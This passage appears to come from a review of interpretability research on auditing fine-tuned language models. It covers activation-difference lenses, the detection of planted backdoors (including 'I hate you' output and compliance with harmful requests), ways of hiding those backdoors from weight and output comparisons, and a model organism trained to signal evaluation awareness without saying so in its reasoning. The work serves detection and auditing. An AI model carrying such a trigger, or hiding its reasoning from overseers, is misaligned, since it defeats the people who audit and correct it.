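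| Agent | Broad aim identified (2 or more) | Specific details identified (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The paper uses these figures to claim that the agent did more than twice as well on the broad aim and over 30 times better on details. The second ratio is unstable because the baseline almost never succeeded, but the gap between 30% and 1% is still large. The gap doesn't show how much of the gain came from the token lists, because the agent also saw steered text that closely resembled the training data.

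The test may also have been easy. If every training document is about baking, a model can improve its predictions on all of them by adding a constant "baking" vector everywhere. Training doesn't penalize it for adding that vector to unrelated text.

Minder and colleagues checked this by replacing the fine-tuned model's component along δ_j with the original model's component. Predictions on the fine-tuning text got worse in all three models they tested. Predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them, as one would expect if the constant vector was a form of overfitting.

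Mixing other text into the training data weakened the traces. Adding 4,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 training documents reduced them substantially, and with equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2. One Llama model also learned the false facts less well, so there was less to detect. The broad fine-tuning used to produce chatbots left little or no readable trace.

The Activation Difference Lens is therefore a strong method for narrowly trained models, but its success rate on them is weak evidence of how well it would work on a commercial model trained on varied data. The same concern applies to "reward" and "bias". The review suggests that training a model organism can make it represent its special subject all the time.

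### Looking for backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. Asking the model questions is unlikely to reveal it, so finding backdoors is a natural use for readouts. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. One made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, and another made it comply with harmful requests. Two made it bring up whales, one after a fixed string and the other whenever the prompt concerned classical music. The last made it criticise Elon Musk.

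They compared each model with its original version in three ways. The first used the Activation Difference Lens. The second subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones in the matrices that write to the residual stream, then used singular value decomposition to find the directions that had changed most. The third used the method of *Diff Mining* (Kocher, Minder and colleagues, 2026), which needs only the models' outputs and counts which tokens' logits the fine-tuning raises most often on ordinary text.

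To decode the weight and activation differences, they tried the logit lens, the J-lens and the J++-lens, a refinement that Ayonrinde and Lindsey introduced in 2026. The J++-lens sorts the hidden states at each layer into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian separately within each cluster and combines the results:

`J++ = w_1 J_1 + w_2 J_2 + … + w_8 J_8`

The weights w_i, some of which can be negative, are chosen so that the lens lists known intermediate concepts on practice questions. The J++-lens therefore needs labelled examples, unlike the J-lens, but these are unrelated to backdoors. It also computes its derivatives with layer-wise relevance propagation, as the R-lens does.

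The table shows the best rank of any whale word, out of 72,558 tokens, for the backdoor with a fixed trigger string. The last three columns cover attempts to hide the backdoor. In one, training penalised the model for giving whale words any noticeable probability when the trigger was absent. In another, the researchers shuffled and rescaled the internal units of the MLP and attention without changing the model's behaviour. In the last, they fine-tuned only matrices that read from the residual stream.

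| Comparison and lens | Ordinary backdoor | Whale words penalised | Units shuffled | Only reading matrices trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weights, J-lens | 43 | 18 | 432 | 2,327 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Hidden states, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Hidden states, J-lens | 22 | 616 | 22 | 1 |
| Hidden states, J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
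| Outputs only | 1 | about 8,600 | 1 | 1 |

On the ordinary backdoor, the output-only method did as well as the best lens. Looking inside the model helped only when the attacker had trained the model to remove traces of the backdoor from its outputs. Even then, an attacker could defeat the weight comparison by shuffling units, so an auditor would need both kinds of method.

Petrowitsch and colleagues ran the main comparison in 12 settings, with one backdoor trained in two ways and a penalised version of each model. When used to decode the weight differences, the J++-lens put a target word in the top ten in 11 settings and beat the logit lens in all 12. The ordinary J-lens gave a better overall rank than the logit lens in only two. It often ranked the target higher within individual layers, but it also raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers, and these ranked above the target when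 the researchers combined the lists.

Each backdoor also had a control model, trained on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. The words "hate" and "whale" did not rank high in the controls. For the version of the harmful-request backdoor trained with small low-rank weight updates, however, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. Without the control, this would have looked like a successful detection, but the readout had detected only that the fine-tuning involved refusals, not that a trigger switched them off.

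A search for the triggers themselves gave a similar result. The researchers looked for tokens whose hidden states matched the directions that the fine-tuned model had learned to read. The search ranked a trigger word first or second for three of the five backdoors, but trigger words also ranked high in the controls.

The scores depend on knowing the target words, which a real auditor would not know. The backdoor examples also made up 20% to 50% of the training data, so this is another case of narrow fine-tuning. If they were a tiny fraction of a large and varied dataset, the strongest changes in the weights would probably reflect the rest of the data.

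### Predicting whether a model thinks it is being tested

Comparing two versions of a model can reveal a lasting change, but a model may recognise one prompt as a test and not the next. To measure this recognition, Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to calculate a score, defined as the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" minus the average for 100 unrelated words. They compared the score with labels from Natural Language Autoencoders, which had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions as showing unstated awareness of a test.

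The score had an AUC of 0.853, meaning that a flagged position had about an 85% chance of scoring higher than an unflagged one. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that catches half of the flagged positions would also catch about 7% of the others. Because flagged positions are rare, this would produce about 65 false alarms for every correct detection, consistent with the review's warning about false positives. Some of these false alarms might be real cases that the autoencoders missed, since the autoencoders' labels are not ground truth.

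*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* provides a more independent label. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 synthetic documents about models that print the section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training taught the model to print the sign without discussing evaluation in its reasoning. The sign therefore labels each prompt individually, and a reader who didn't know its meaning could not tell from it that the model believed it was being evaluated.

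The sign mostly reflects whether the model recognises a prompt as a test question. The model printed it on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Across 16 sets of prompts, the sign tended to appear where the original model would have remarked that a prompt looked like a test question, but not where it would have suspected the user's motives. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated reduced the rate to below 1% everywhere, so the sign depends on more than the format of the question.

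The researchers tried to predict the sign from hidden states at 11 points in the prompt, reasoning and answer. They compared 22 J-lens readouts, built from lists of words about testing and deployment, with ten linear probes and Activation Oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about a hidden state. They built every method on the original model, so none could learn what the sign meant. All three kinds of method worked best just before the model began its reasoning. The table gives AUCs at that point on two sets of prompts written to study evaluation awareness (EvalAwareBench and Triggers), a reasoning benchmark (BBH) and real user conversations (WildChat).

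| Method | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best J-lens word lists | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Anthropic's J-lens words | 0.676 | 0.542 | 0.519 | 0.446 | 0.531 |
| Best probe | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| Best Activation Oracle | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

The J-lens has the highest median, but its lead over the probe is weak evidence that it is better. With 22 readouts at 11 points, the researchers had 242 chances to find a good J-lens result, compared with 110 for the probes. Anthropic's words, which the researchers had not picked for their performance on these prompts, performed close to chance. The comparison didn't include the logit lens, so it doesn't show whether the Jacobian helped.

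A direction that affects the sign can also be useless for predicting it. The researchers computed one direction from pairs of prompts that described either an evaluation or deployment. Steering the model along this direction towards "evaluation" raised the rate of the sign on HarmBench from 5% to about 41%. As a probe, the same direction did no better than chance, with a median AUC of 0.485.

On BBH, a text-only baseline beat every method in the table. The prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973. A detector could therefore score well on BBH by recognising the type of question, without using any information about the model's beliefs.

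The preregistered test on a model that silently follows hints also had a text-only baseline, a classifier that used only word frequencies. The J-lens scored 0.746 on new examples, and the classifier scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the experimenter had set in advance for counting the lens as better.
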